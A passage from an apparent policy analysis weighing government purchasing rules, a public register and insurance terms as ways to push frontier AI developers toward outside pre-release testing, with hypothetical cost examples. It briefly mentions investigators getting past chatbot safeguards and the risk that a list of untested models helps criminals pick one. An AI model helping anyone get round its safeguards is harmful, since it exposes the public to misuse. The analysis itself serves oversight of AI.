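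### Testing as a condition of purchase

The government could refuse to buy a frontier model that no qualified outsider had tested before release. Under current purchasing rules, agencies ask for documents but not for such testing. In the hypothetical example of the $200m contract, a modest added risk of losing the contract was enough to make testing worthwhile, so even a rule with many exceptions could change developers' decisions.

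The first problem is testing capacity. CAISI completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it did nearly all of them after its first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, including its work on Chinese models. xAI alone released a new version of Grok in each of July, August and September 2026. Five developers releasing models at that pace would need about five tests a month. With its small budget, CAISI would have to test more superficially or leave agencies waiting for models they need.

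The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Its author, Mingyan Liu, worries that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The centers already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from developers. Liu accepts that another step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable. Although her proposal concerns the order's benchmark, the same centers could also test models for a purchasing rule.

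The second problem is political misuse. AP reports that officials recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the administration could alter or mute CAISI's findings. Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon, has a role in the president's new Super Intelligence Force. If every sale required a government test, officials could punish a company they disliked by delaying its model's test. If the benchmark were classified, the company would also struggle to contest the result.

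Liu's research centers would only partly solve this, because much of their money comes from the Pentagon. It would be safer to let the supplier choose among several approved testers, including private ones, and to let the sale go ahead if none finished by a deadline. The government would also have to give written reasons for rejecting a model. Private testers that want repeat business may be too lenient with developers, but an agency could limit that by publishing each tester's record, including the faults it missed.

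### A public register

A public register could list every frontier model on sale and state whether anyone outside the company tested it before release, who did so, and for how long. This would help buyers, who usually can't tell which developers have avoided outside testing.

How much a register would help depends on how much buyers care about testing. In the earlier example, the buyer had a 20% chance of finding out that a developer had abstained, and abstaining carried a 10% chance of a lost sale. If a register raised the chance of finding out to 90%, the chance of a lost sale would rise to 45%. But corporate buyers seem to care much less than the example assumes. If only 2% of those who found out would walk away, the register would raise the chance of a lost sale from 0.4% to 1.8%. On $500m of business, that would add $7m in expected losses, far less than the $43m cost of testing. A register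 would be cheap, though, and governments, insurers and journalists could use it too.

The main objection is that an entry marked "untested" could be unfair. A small open-source developer may have asked for a test and found no willing tester, and the White House left most such developers out of its briefing. A British tester may have had no access because the US government asked the developer to wait. The register would need a separate entry for models whose developers offered them for testing but found no tester.

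The label "tested" could also mislead, because it would cover both a month of work by specialists with the safeguards off and an afternoon with the finished chatbot. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of even well-tested chatbots. Whoever ran the register would have to decide which tests count. That is a smaller power than deciding who may sell to the government, but officials could still abuse it by refusing to recognize a tester they disliked. A university or an international body might run the register better.

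A list of untested models could also help criminals choose one. This risk is probably small, because people who want a model with weak safeguards can already find one by trying a few.

### Insurance terms

Insurers could charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, if no outsider had tested its model. They would have their own money at stake, and because several insurers compete, no official could shut a company out of the market. Insurers already do something similar for buildings, charging less for those with sprinklers.

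In a hypothetical example, a developer pays a 4% premium, or $20m a year, for $500m of liability cover. If outside testing costs $43m, the insurer would have to charge an untested developer more than three times as much for testing to save money. But most of the $43m is the cost of delaying the release. If the insurer accepted a test done after the release, the developer would pay only the $5m for staff, and a surcharge of just over 25% would be enough. So insurers could probably persuade developers to accept outside tests fairly easily, but not necessarily before release.

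Insurers also have little history to base prices on. They know roughly how often warehouses burn down, but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind outside testers look for, so many would rather not cover the risk at all. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

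An insurer also has no reason to charge for damage above a policy's limit. If a model helped someone cause $100bn of damage, an insurer with a $500m policy would lose only $500m. The largest developers may not need insurance. SpaceX, for example, has enough cash to pay for most ordinary lawsuits itself. A law could require every frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of cover, as car owners must, but legislators would have to choose the amount, and if they set it high, only the richest developers might be able to buy it.
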